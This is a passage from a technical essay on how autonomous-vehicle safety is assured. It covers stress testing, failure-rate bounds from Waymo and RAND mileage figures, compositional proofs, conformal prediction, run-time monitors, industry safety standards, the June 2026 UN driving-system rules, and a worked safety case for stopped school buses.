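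Most random scenes are easy, so engineers often add an optimiser. It gives each run a score, such as the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, and changes the scene in whatever direction lowers the score. On the patched braking network, whether this works depends on the starting gap. The network's command is too low only between 35 and 38 m, which is 7.5 percent of the permitted gaps, and 20 random tests would miss that range about one time in five. An optimiser that starts at any gap above 10 m and keeps moving towards weaker braking ends up at 36 m, the worst case. If it starts well below 10 m, small changes to the gap leave the command at 1, so it has no direction to follow and stops without finding a failure.

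Adaptive stress testing searches over whole sequences of events. At each moment, a program chooses disturbances, such as how a pedestrian speeds up or how much noise the sensors add. It receives a reward for causing a crash and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance, and over many runs it learns which sequences score highest. The penalty matters because almost any car will hit a pedestrian who sprints in front of it at the last moment, and engineers learn little from such a crash.

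A search that finds no failures may have tested the wrong scenes. Its results also don't give a failure rate, because it picks scenes for their difficulty. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that the tools for such searches find counterexamples but provide no probabilities.

When a search finds no failures, engineers need some measure of how much it covered. For the stopped school bus, five makes of bus, four light patterns, four directions of approach and three road widths give 240 combinations, so a search that tried 60 of them has covered a quarter. Even full coverage requires only one example of each combination, and it includes only the factors engineers listed. It would leave out a wrong answer from a remote worker, for example, if nobody had thought to list that possibility.

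### How many trials without a failure are enough

Random trials do give a failure rate, as long as they are independent and come from $D$. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

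The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. The retrained highway network had no crashes in 1,000 random runs, so its crash rate over such runs is probably below 0.3 percent. That is still consistent with the thousands of crashes that verification found.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the best-known use of this reasoning. American traffic kills about one person per 100 million miles, and RAND, a research institute, calculated that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to match that rate with 95 percent confidence. The exact figure behind the calculation is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes from RAND's full report. The rule reproduces RAND's result:

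$$n = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It also reports driving over 4 million miles a week, so it probably passed 275 million in early July.

That doesn't mean it has passed RAND's test, which allows no deaths. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit him or her, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Nothing in that account suggests that the Waymo car was to blame, but the national death rate also includes deaths regardless of blame, so an analyst cannot simply leave this one out. With one death, the upper bound rises from $3/n$ to about $4.74/n$:

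| Evidence | Deaths counted | 95% upper bound, deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's test, 275 million miles | 0 | 1.09 |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | 0 | 1.10 |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | 1 | 1.75 |

The last row is a little unfair to Waymo. The national rate counts each death once over the miles of all vehicles, while a rate based on every fatal crash involving a Waymo would, if applied to all vehicles, count a two-vehicle crash twice, once for each vehicle. A fair comparison needs the rate at which human-driven vehicles are involved in fatal crashes, which is higher than 1.09. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

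A good car can also easily fail RAND's test. A car twice as safe as the average driver would still average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22 percent chance of driving that far without one.

Comparing safety with human drivers takes far fewer miles for more common outcomes. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the benchmark rate. The 95 percent upper bound for three crashes is only about 0.03 per million miles, so chance cannot explain the difference.

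An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, reached a similar result. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic adds that crashes with injuries were 81 percent less frequent, but that in Austin the overall crash rate was 4 percent higher than for humans.

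Some of the reduction in injuries may come from empty cars, which have no occupants to hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least one. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Empty cars probably explain only a small part of the difference, because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82 percent, and those depend less on who is aboard.

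The trials aren't fully independent either. All the cars run similar software, so one unfamiliar condition can make many of them fail on the same day, as the Atlanta flood did. A fleet can therefore drive millions of uneventful miles and then have several failures at once, so a bound that treats every mile as an independent trial will be too optimistic.

### New conditions and new software

Miles driven are evidence only about conditions like those in which the car drove them. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out that Waymo's five cities get almost no snow and that the comparison with human drivers does not adjust for some differences, such as the time of day. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes IIHS president David Harkey's warning that the current system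 of data collection is not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check whether a guarantee from one environment still applies in another. The method uses data from the old environment to estimate a range for each probability of a perception error. A model checker then finds the highest chance of failure that any values in those ranges allow. Finally, the method uses data from the new environment to calculate the probability that its error rates lie inside the old ranges.

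Suppose the proof allows the perception system to miss between 1 and 3 percent of pedestrians, and the system misses 28 of 1,000 in a new city. If every miss rate was equally plausible beforehand, the true rate has about a 60 percent chance of being in that range. With 40 misses, the chance is about 3 percent. The car may still be safe, but the proof is no longer a good reason to think so.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial path-following task and on a simulated car that estimates its position on a hill from images. They report that it reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. Because the method needs data from the new environment in advance, it can help a company decide whether to start operating in a city, but it cannot detect that a car has just driven into fog.

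Software updates raise a similar problem. Waymo's total mileage goes back to 2019 and combines many software versions. According to the company, the school-bus fault first appeared in its August 2025 release, so no number of earlier miles could have revealed it.

The strictest approach counts only miles driven by the current software version, which leaves very little evidence. At 4 million miles a week, a version that has been on the road for six weeks has covered 24 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the national rate. Reaching 275 million miles would take 69 weeks, during which the company couldn't change the software.

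A compromise is to give old miles a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = n_{\text{new}} + w\, n_{\text{old}}$$

With 24 million new miles, 247 million old ones and $w = 0.5$, the weighted total is 147.5 million miles. If there were no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate is about 2.0 per 100 million miles. However, the mileage does not determine $w$. Engineers can argue for a high value by replaying old logs through the new version and examining every scene in which it acts differently. That is still an argument about similarity, and a replay cannot show how other drivers would have responded to the new behaviour.

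### Combining proofs with tests

An update usually changes only part of the software. If engineers have separate evidence for each part, they need to renew the evidence only for the parts that changed. Vin and colleagues built a tool, ScenicProver, that combines proofs, simulations and assumptions about the parts into one probability for the whole system.

Their main example is an emergency braking system that must keep a car more than 5 m behind the vehicle ahead. It measures the distance by radar, laser and camera and uses the middle reading of the three. The calculation goes as follows:

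1. State what each part guarantees and when. The radar is accurate to 0.1 m if the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser is accurate to 0.1 m without rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee.

2. Prove what follows. The middle of three readings can never lie outside the range between the radar and laser readings. If both are accurate, so is the result, whatever the camera reports. This settles 35 percent of the scenes without any simulation. A second proof shows that the controller brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short.

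3. Test the remaining 65 percent. In eight hours of simulation, the distance was wrong in 197 of 3,643 valid runs.

4. Count the proved scenes as passes, which gives 197 failures in 5,519 runs. The true rate of accurate perception is then at least 95.59 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence.

5. Add the brakes. Vin and colleagues assume that full braking works as specified at least 99 percent of the time, also with 99.9 percent confidence. In the worst case, perception failures and brake failures never coincide, so their rates add up.

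The result for the whole system is

$$0.9559 + 0.99 - 1 = 0.9459$$

so the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59 percent of cases, with 99.8 percent confidence. Without the proof for the two good sensors, the same eight hours of simulation gave 91.55 percent. The combined method had already done better than that after 15 minutes.

Vin and colleagues formally assume that all pieces of evidence are independent, which lets them multiply the two confidence levels. This assumption hardly matters here, because adding the two 0.1 percent risks of error also gives a confidence level of 99.8 percent. The bound depends much more on the simulator and the manufacturers' figures. For example, if the 99 percent for the brakes comes from tests on dry roads, it doesn't hold for the rainy scenes in which the laser also fails. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future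 work.

The example also contains no learned component. The text describes the camera system as machine learning, but the simulation replaces it with the true distance plus a little random noise. A real network's mistakes persist from frame to frame and depend on what is in the picture. The experiment therefore shows that the calculation works, but the harder test on a real perception network has not yet been done.

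The proofs may become faster to write. Vin and colleagues wrote the proofs for the braking system by hand, which took significant time. For a second example, a drone flying along a wall, the coding assistant Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes, and a proof checker confirmed them.

### Conformal prediction

A perception network usually outputs a single best guess. Conformal prediction turns that guess into a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 90 percent. It uses only the probabilities that the network assigns to each answer and some labelled images not used in training, so it works without access to the weights.

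Suppose that a network estimates whether a car is left of the lane centre, in the centre or right of it, and that engineers have 99 images whose true positions they know. For each image, they subtract the network's probability for the true position from 1. They take the 90th smallest of the 99 results, which might be 0.7. The prediction set for a new image then includes every position with a probability of at least $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$. If the network assigns 0.55 to left, 0.35 to centre and 0.10 to right, the set is "left or centre".

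The guarantee holds because a new image's shortfall is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, and in 90 of them it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the original 99. The argument works for any network, but a bad one produces sets too large to be useful. It requires exchangeability, which means that the new image could swap places with any of the 99 without changing the probabilities. A network calibrated on daytime images therefore has no such guarantee at night.

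Even then, the 90 percent is an average. If one image in nine shows a night scene, the sets could be right 95 percent of the time by day and only 50 percent at night.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, combined such sets with a shield for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. They used a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft. They collected 5,500 images, used 15 percent of them for calibration, and divided the robot's position and heading into 15 states. At each step, the shield let the robot turn or drive straight ahead only if that action was safe enough in every state in the set.

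They then calculated outcomes over up to 30 steps, using the error rates measured on test images. The robot generally left the taxiway or turned too far less often than with an ordinary shield, which trusts the network's best guess. But requiring more certainty made the sets larger, and the robot got stuck when no action was safe for every state in the set. With 95 percent sets this was fairly rare, and the robot completed its run more often than with the ordinary shield. With 99 and 99.5 percent sets it was very likely to get stuck, and the failure rate was low partly because a stopped robot cannot run off the taxiway.

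Driving also undermines the assumption behind the sets. Scarbro and colleagues took the calibration images with the robot at random positions, but the shield's actions make the robot visit some positions more often than others. They suggest collecting new calibration images while the shield is active and repeating the procedure, but leave this for later work. The guarantee also applies to only one image at a time. If errors were independent, sets that are each right 95 percent of the time would all be right over 30 steps only 21 percent of the time.

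### Monitors for unfamiliar conditions

All these bounds assume that the car encounters conditions like those in the data. A run-time monitor can check this assumption while the car drives. One common design records the values inside a network for many training images and raises an alarm when a new image produces values far from all of them. Other designs raise an alarm when the network's confidence is low. A conformal set that suddenly includes most of the possible states is a similar warning.

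A monitor can also check a proof's assumptions directly. In the braking example, two sensors within specification can never disagree by more than 0.2 m. A larger disagreement means at least one is outside its specification, so an alarm triggered by it is never false. However, the alarm misses every case in which both sensors are wrong by about the same amount.

There is no such exact limit for unfamiliar images, so engineers have to choose a threshold. If only 0.1 percent of ordinary images raise an alarm, a camera that takes 10 images a second would still cause 36 false alarms an hour. Engineers could wait until ten images in a row look unfamiliar, but a car at 20 m/s would travel about 20 m in that time. Uber faced the same trade-off when it added its one-second delay before emergency braking.

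In the experiments described earlier, Miao and colleagues' estimated sets missed the true state in 8.8 percent of the test data, while the highway shield's check on its surroundings was too cautious and would have raised an alarm in most states.

Good test results are also hard to interpret. Farrell and colleagues describe a space debris collection robot whose monitors detected faults that researchers had deliberately introduced. Such a test doesn't measure how often a monitor misses conditions that nobody anticipated, which are the main reason for having one.

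### Choosing a safe fallback

The car has to respond to an alarm somehow, and for some machines the right response is obvious. Farrell and colleagues also describe a mine-inspection drone that responds to a failure by flying back along its own path, which was clear a few minutes earlier, but a car in traffic cannot retrace its path this way.

Braking hard can cause a rear-end collision, and pulling over requires the car to find a free space using the same perception system it has just flagged as unreliable. Handing over to a person, in the car or at a remote desk, works only if that person is attentive and judges the scene correctly. Driving on slowly is sometimes best, but not when the road ahead is flooded.

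Stopping in the lane can endanger people outside the car, even though it seems cautious. The Verge Today (2026) recounts a report that a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Delays like this rarely appear in the crash reports that companies send to the federal government. A company could therefore improve its crash statistics by making its cars stop more often, while delaying everyone stuck behind them. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly complains that the companies' safety dashboards can play down unusual cases and minor incidents.

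Scarbro and colleagues mention several options for a stuck robot, including taking another reading, going straight, halting and calling a human, but they do not study which is safest. In traffic, the safest option changes from moment to moment, so the choice of fallback needs the same kind of evidence as the rest of the driving.

### Comparison of the methods

| Method | Access needed | What the claim covers | Typical way of going wrong |
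|---|---|---|---|
| Automated failure search | Black-box, usually with a simulator | The failures it finds | Engineers treat an empty result as evidence of safety |
| Random trials with the $3/n$ bound | Black-box | The failure rate over the situations sampled | The samples differ from real traffic or are not independent |
| Driverless mileage | Crash and mileage records only | Past software in the places where it drove | Deaths are too rare, and updates make old miles less relevant |
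| Validating an old model in a new environment | Black-box for perception, known controller and vehicle motion | The chance that an old guarantee still applies | The new data leave out the conditions that matter |
| Compositional probabilistic verification | Black-box for tested parts, code for proved ones | The simulated system over a stated range of scenes | A figure for one part does not hold in the conditions that the others face |
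| Conformal prediction | The network's probabilities and labelled images | The average share of sets that contain the true answer | The car's own actions or the weather change which images it sees |
| Run-time monitor | Sensor readings and outputs, sometimes values inside the network | The present moment of one drive | It misses a new condition, raises too many false alarms or has no safe fallback |

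## What safety standards and vehicle regulations require

A carmaker may have proofs for a few small parts of its software, test results for the rest, and a record of miles driven. Safety standards describe how to turn such evidence into an argument that the car is safe enough to sell, and regulations determine who has to accept that argument. The standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

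| Document | Subject | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of a car's electronics and software | Voluntary, but carmakers often write it into supplier contracts |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a malfunction | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements inside the vehicle | Voluntary |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Design and testing of a whole automated driving system | Voluntary |
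| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous vehicles | Voluntary |
| AMLAS | A process for building a safety case for a learned component | Voluntary |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval of automated driving systems | Manufacturers seeking approval in countries that apply it, once it is in force |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | The same subject | Manufacturers in countries that write it into national law |

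### Malfunctions, and hazards without one

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard that a malfunction could cause on three scales: how severe the harm would be (S0 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous (E0 to E4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm (C0 to C3). If no rating is zero, the sum of the three numbers determines the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL): 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. Higher levels call for stricter development, while a sum below 7 requires only ordinary quality management.

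Suppose a malfunction could prevent a driverless car from braking for a school bus. The failure might kill a child (S3), and nobody aboard could intervene (C3). If the car meets a stopped school bus at least once a month (E3), the ratings add up to 9, which makes the hazard ASIL C. If it meets one only a few times a year (E2), the hazard is ASIL B.

This scheme works better for a broken sensor or a programming error than for a trained network. Uber's software logged no failure before the Tempe crash, and a network that misses a pedestrian may be running exactly as its developers built it.

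ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), including hazards that arise from weaknesses in a system's design. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that expose these weaknesses. They sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to shrink both hazardous groups.

In these terms, diagnosing a failure turns an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one, and a successful repair makes it safe. But engineers still don't know how many unknown hazardous scenarios remain. To estimate that number, they need tests not chosen for a known difficulty, such as random scenes or long drives on public roads.

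### What "absence of unreasonable risk" means

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, without specifying a numerical threshold. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a risk is unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts".

One way to write the claim is to let $\lambda_h$ be the rate at which hazard $h$ causes harm, and $r_h$ the highest acceptable rate for harm of that severity:

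$$\lambda_h \le r_h \quad \text{for every hazard } h$$

A guarantee in the earlier sense, $\forall x \in S: P(x, g(x))$, allows no failure anywhere in $S$, whereas the risk claim allows failures that are rare enough or mild enough. For example, a fleet might meet 1,000 stopped school buses a week, fail to stop for one in 10,000, and injure a child in one of every 1,000 such failures. It would then commit a violation about every ten weeks and injure a child about once in 190 years. Whether that risk is unreasonable depends on $r_h$, which engineers cannot work out from driving data.

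A system can also have no failures within its specification and still pose an unreasonable risk, as the braking network does when the car is going too fast.

A good average safety record may not be enough either. Waymo recalled its cars over the school-bus fault even though it said they did better than human drivers. Once a company knows about a dangerous fault and can correct it with a software update, it is hard to call leaving the fault in place reasonable, even if it rarely causes harm.

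### ISO/PAS 8800, clause by clause

In December 2024, ISO published the final version of its guidance on AI in road vehicles as a publicly available specification (PAS), which requires less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. The full text is for sale, but the scope statement and contents list are free.

According to ISO's scope statement, the guidance applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers hardware faults and systematic errors, as ISO 26262 does, but also "output insufficiencies" such as a missed pedestrian. It focuses on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. It gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, such as a network that grades another network's driving. It aims to help developers construct "a convincing safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk",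 which does not require the absence of all failures.

ISO's contents list shows that Clause 8 covers assurance arguments, including their context, the categories of evidence, and the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. A safety case usually needs both. For example, the safety case for a school-bus detector might set a maximum acceptable miss rate and argue, largely on qualitative grounds, that the test images resemble the streets of Austin.

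Clause 9 covers the step from a requirement on the vehicle to requirements on the AI. Its headings include refining the definition of the input space, managing uncertainty, and choosing metrics and thresholds. Take "stop for school buses" as an example. A car at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) that reacts in one second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 58 m to stop. If it should stop 6 m short of the bus, the detector must recognise the stop arm from

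$$17.9 \times 1 + \frac{17.9^2}{2 \times 4} + 6 \approx 64\ \text{m}$$

The requirement might then be to recognise an extended stop arm from 64 m, by day and in rain, with at most one miss in 10,000. The distance and miss rate are precise, but "in rain" is a description in words, which has the same problem as specifying camera images for a proof.

Clause 12, on verification and validation, separates tests of an AI component from tests of the AI system that contains it. The distinction matters because a detector can pass its own tests even if the planner doesn't use its output, just as some driving models produce written reasoning that doesn't affect how they drive.

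Clause 13 covers safety analysis, including analysis based on test results. For example, if a detector misses a stop arm against a bright sky, engineers would ask what else it might miss in those conditions and which of those mistakes could hurt someone.

Clause 14 covers the period after sale, including collecting field data, evaluating the risks found in the data, and periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument. One subclause deals with "re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment". This sequence fits experiments on repair, which have found that retraining can correct one failure and cause another.

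### UL 4600, ISO/TS 5083 and AMLAS

UL, an American safety-testing organisation, published the first edition of UL 4600 in 2020. Koopman, who criticised the companies' safety dashboards, led the drafting. Under the standard, a developer writes a safety case that addresses long lists of possible hazards and weaknesses, and independent assessors check it. The standard sets no pass mark for driving, but it calls for safety performance indicators, measurements chosen to show when a claim in the safety case has become false. One indicator could be the number of violations per 10,000 encounters with school buses.

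ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, applies to the whole automated driving system rather than the AI inside it. It covers design, verification and validation for systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain (ODD).

AMLAS is more of a recipe. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. It has six stages, which for a school-bus detector would look like this:

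1. Define the detector's role. The vehicle must stop for school buses, so engineers decide what the detector contributes and what other parts do.

2. Write requirements for the detector, such as the 64 m range, and for its robustness to rain, dirt on the lens and partly hidden buses.

3. Collect data and justify them. The images should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, so they need buses from every manufacturer used in the area.

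4. Train the model and justify the choices, such as the type of network.

5. Verify the model on data that its developers have not seen, by testing, formal verification or both.

6. Install the model in the car, test it there, and check while driving that the assumptions from the earlier stages still hold.

Each stage contributes to the safety case as well as to the engineering. If a stage reveals a problem, engineers go back to an earlier one. For example, if the detector fails verification on buses at dusk, they may have to get more dusk images or exclude dusk from the operational design domain.

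### Proof as one kind of evidence

None of these documents is known to require a formal proof of a learned component to establish safety. ISO 26262 comes closest, in its part on software, which rates methods for verifying a unit of code at each ASIL. It rates formal verification as "recommended" at levels C and D and makes no recommendation either way at A and B. Testing against requirements is "highly recommended" at every level. A developer can therefore comply without a proof, even at ASIL D.

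These ratings were also written for conventional code. A proof that a program carries out a network's arithmetic correctly would satisfy the recommendation for that program, but it wouldn't show that the network recognises school buses.

AMLAS accepts formal verification alongside testing, and UL 4600 lets developers choose their evidence. No heading in clauses 5 to 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 mentions formal proof, although several mention testing. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a general AI standard, explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, but it does not require carmakers to use them.

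Requiring a proof for every learned component would keep most modern driving software off the road, because its networks are too large for any current tool to verify on realistic camera images. Regulators could instead require proofs for small components, such as a run-time monitor that checks braking commands. The UN rules don't specifically require proofs for such components, but a manufacturer may include such a proof in its safety case.

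### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum voted for two texts with the same technical requirements. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty, under which an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale and other member countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty, whose members write such rules into their own law. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the vehicle-security firm AUTOCRYPT, explains that members of the 1998 treaty may use either approval by an authority or self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles comply.

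Regulation No. 185 cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 treaty that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to enter into force in roughly a month, which was too early for this regulation.

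The global technical regulation has no such waiting period, but it binds manufacturers only in countries that adopt it. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that members of the 1998 treaty should start the process of adopting all or part of it. A member that decides it cannot do so must notify the forum in writing and give the reason.

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the draft's central requirement is that an automated driving system be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley notes that the draft sets no single performance figure for demonstrating this. In session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative,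 who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

Manufacturers have four main duties:

- They must run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system. The NTSB's main criticisms of Uber concern this kind of management.
- They must test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that their test environments are credible. The highway simulator in which "brake" could make a car speed up should not pass such a check.
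- They must write a safety case, which the approval authority reviews under Regulation No. 185, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).
- They must monitor their vehicles in service, report on their performance, and fit each vehicle with a system that stores safety-relevant data.

The stored data will help investigators reconstruct a crash, as logs did in Tempe, although an end-to-end model may have no list of detected objects to record.

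The safety case must describe how the manufacturer selects test scenarios to cover "the reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions" that the system will encounter, according to the text quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. This demands less than covering every situation, and people can dispute what is reasonably foreseeable. After the violation of January 2026, engineers can easily foresee a remote worker wrongly saying that a school bus has no active signals, but perhaps fewer would have listed that case a year earlier.

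The drafters have also disagreed about who counts as a road user. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the new definition would require a car to respond to insects. The drafters left the question for a later meeting.

### The competent and careful driver

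The human benchmark also needs interpretation. A British proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would require each manufacturer to explain how it applies the benchmark, and would allow both reference-driver and behaviour-based approaches.

A reference driver is a simple model of a person. Suppose the model takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, it needs

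$$20 \times 1 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 45\ \text{m}$$

to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 50 m ahead and the automated car hits them, the car has done worse than the benchmark. If the pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, the reference driver would have hit them too, although perhaps at a lower speed.

This calculation takes the speed of 20 m/s as given. A careful driver might have slowed to 10 m/s beside a row of parked vans near a school, and would then have needed only about 16 m to stop. An approach based on behaviour could require the car to slow down there, so it is a better test of "careful" driving, but someone has to list the behaviours. The two approaches could lead to opposite verdicts on the same crash, which is a good reason to make manufacturers explain their choice.

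### Unfinished parts of the UN rules

The draft guidance on the new rules explains them and gives examples but adds no obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The drafting group is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the agenda listed by GlobalAutoRegs includes end-to-end systems and the safety-case provisions. Another UN group is drafting a text on managing AI risks in vehicles and has not yet decided whether to add an entry on human oversight and controllability, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

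The FIA, the international motoring federation, supports the rules. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, its advocacy director calls them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology.

### The United States, the European Union and Britain

The United States has no federal approval step for driving software. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which is written specifically for automated driving systems. NHTSA can act after a defect appears, as it did over school buses. On 31 July 2026 it began updating its voluntary guidance. The update may include chapters on safety management, safety cases, and verification and validation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the comment period is scheduled to end on 31 July 2027, so new guidance may take a while.

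The European Union requires vehicles to be approved before sale. Since 2022, its rules for fully automated vehicles have combined tests with documents from the manufacturer. The documents must show that the vehicle is free from unreasonable safety risks because, according to the EU text, such systems are too complex for performance requirements and tests alone. EU law can adopt a UN regulation either as a requirement or as an alternative to EU rules, according to the European Commission (2025). The EU's AI Act mostly leaves cars to vehicle law. Its duties for high-risk AI don't apply to cars directly, but the Commission must take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

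Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government said in 2025 it planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. Britain also belongs to the 1958 treaty and helped draft the UN rules.

China's representative told the drafters that the country's national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

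### A small safety case for stopped school buses

Suppose a robotaxi company wants to claim that its cars pose no unreasonable risk to children at school buses. It sets a target of at most one violation per 10,000 encounters and has to defend that number to an assessor. The engineers identify three ways in which a violation can happen: the detector misses the bus's signals (probability $p_d$), the car drives on although it has detected them ($p_m$), or a remote worker wrongly tells the car that they are off ($p_r$). The total probability of a violation is then at most

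$$p \le p_d + p_m + p_r$$

For the detector, the company runs 3,000 independent test encounters without a miss. The $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent.

The engineers add a small program after the planner to keep the car from driving on. It holds the car still whenever the detector reports active signals, unless a remote worker has said the signals are off. The program is simple enough to verify, so the engineers prove that it always does this. This makes $p_m$ zero as long as the brakes work and the installed code matches the proof.

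Remote workers answer 1,000 practice questions and get two wrong. The 95 percent upper bound for two errors is about $6.3/n$, or 0.63 percent. If the cars ask for help in 5 percent of encounters, this adds about 0.03 percent. The total is

$$0.10\% + 0 + 0.03\% = 0.13\%$$

This is 13 times the target. A fleet with 1,000 encounters a week could commit about 47 violations in a 36-week school year without contradicting the evidence. Showing that the detector alone meets the target would take 30,000 tests without a miss, and that would leave no allowance for errors by the remote workers.

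| Evidence | What it supports | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of an earlier violation | The new program addresses a cause that really occurred | Other causes may remain |
| Tests of the detector and the workers | Upper bounds on their error rates | Staged encounters may be easier than real ones |
| Proof about the added program | The car never drives on while it has a report of active signals and no contrary answer | It does not cover a bus that the detector misses |
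| Field data | The violation rate in real traffic | They come only after children have been exposed to the risk, and some violations go unrecorded |

Field data could close part of the gap. Ten weeks (10,000 encounters) without a violation would lower the bound to 0.03 percent, provided the company reliably notices violations.

By Waymo's account, the fault in its August 2025 software falls under $p_m$, so a program like this one would have prevented it. The January 2026 violation, in which a remote worker gave the wrong answer, falls under $p_r$. If the engineers had not thought of remote workers, their case would have had only two terms and a lower total, and an assessor might not have noticed the omission.

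### Approval after a change

Each piece of evidence in a safety case depends on particular parts of the software, so an update can make some of the evidence out of date. If the company in the example retrains its detector, the 3,000 tests no longer apply, because they measured a different network. The proof about the added program is still valid, because it takes the detector's report as given. The practice questions still show how often workers err, but the engineers have to check how often the new detector asks for help. If it asks in 10 percent of encounters instead of 5, the workers' contribution doubles to about 0.06 percent.

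Retraining an end-to-end model can change any part of its behaviour, so in principle all evidence about the model needs renewing. This favours designs in which a small, separately verified component makes the final decision.

Members of the 1958 treaty already regulate software updates through UN Regulation No. 156, which requires manufacturers to have a process for deciding whether an update affects an approved system. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority before releasing it. The United States has no equivalent step. Waymo, for example, filed its school-bus recall after installing the fix.

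Prior approval gives an independent assessor a chance to catch a regression like the one Waymo says its August update introduced. But it can also delay an urgent repair while cars with the fault stay on the road. A sensible compromise would let a company restrict its ODD immediately but require approval before it lifts the restriction. Under that rule, Waymo would have needed approval to lift its restriction on freeway construction zones, which it lifted too early.

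### Persuasive but unsound arguments

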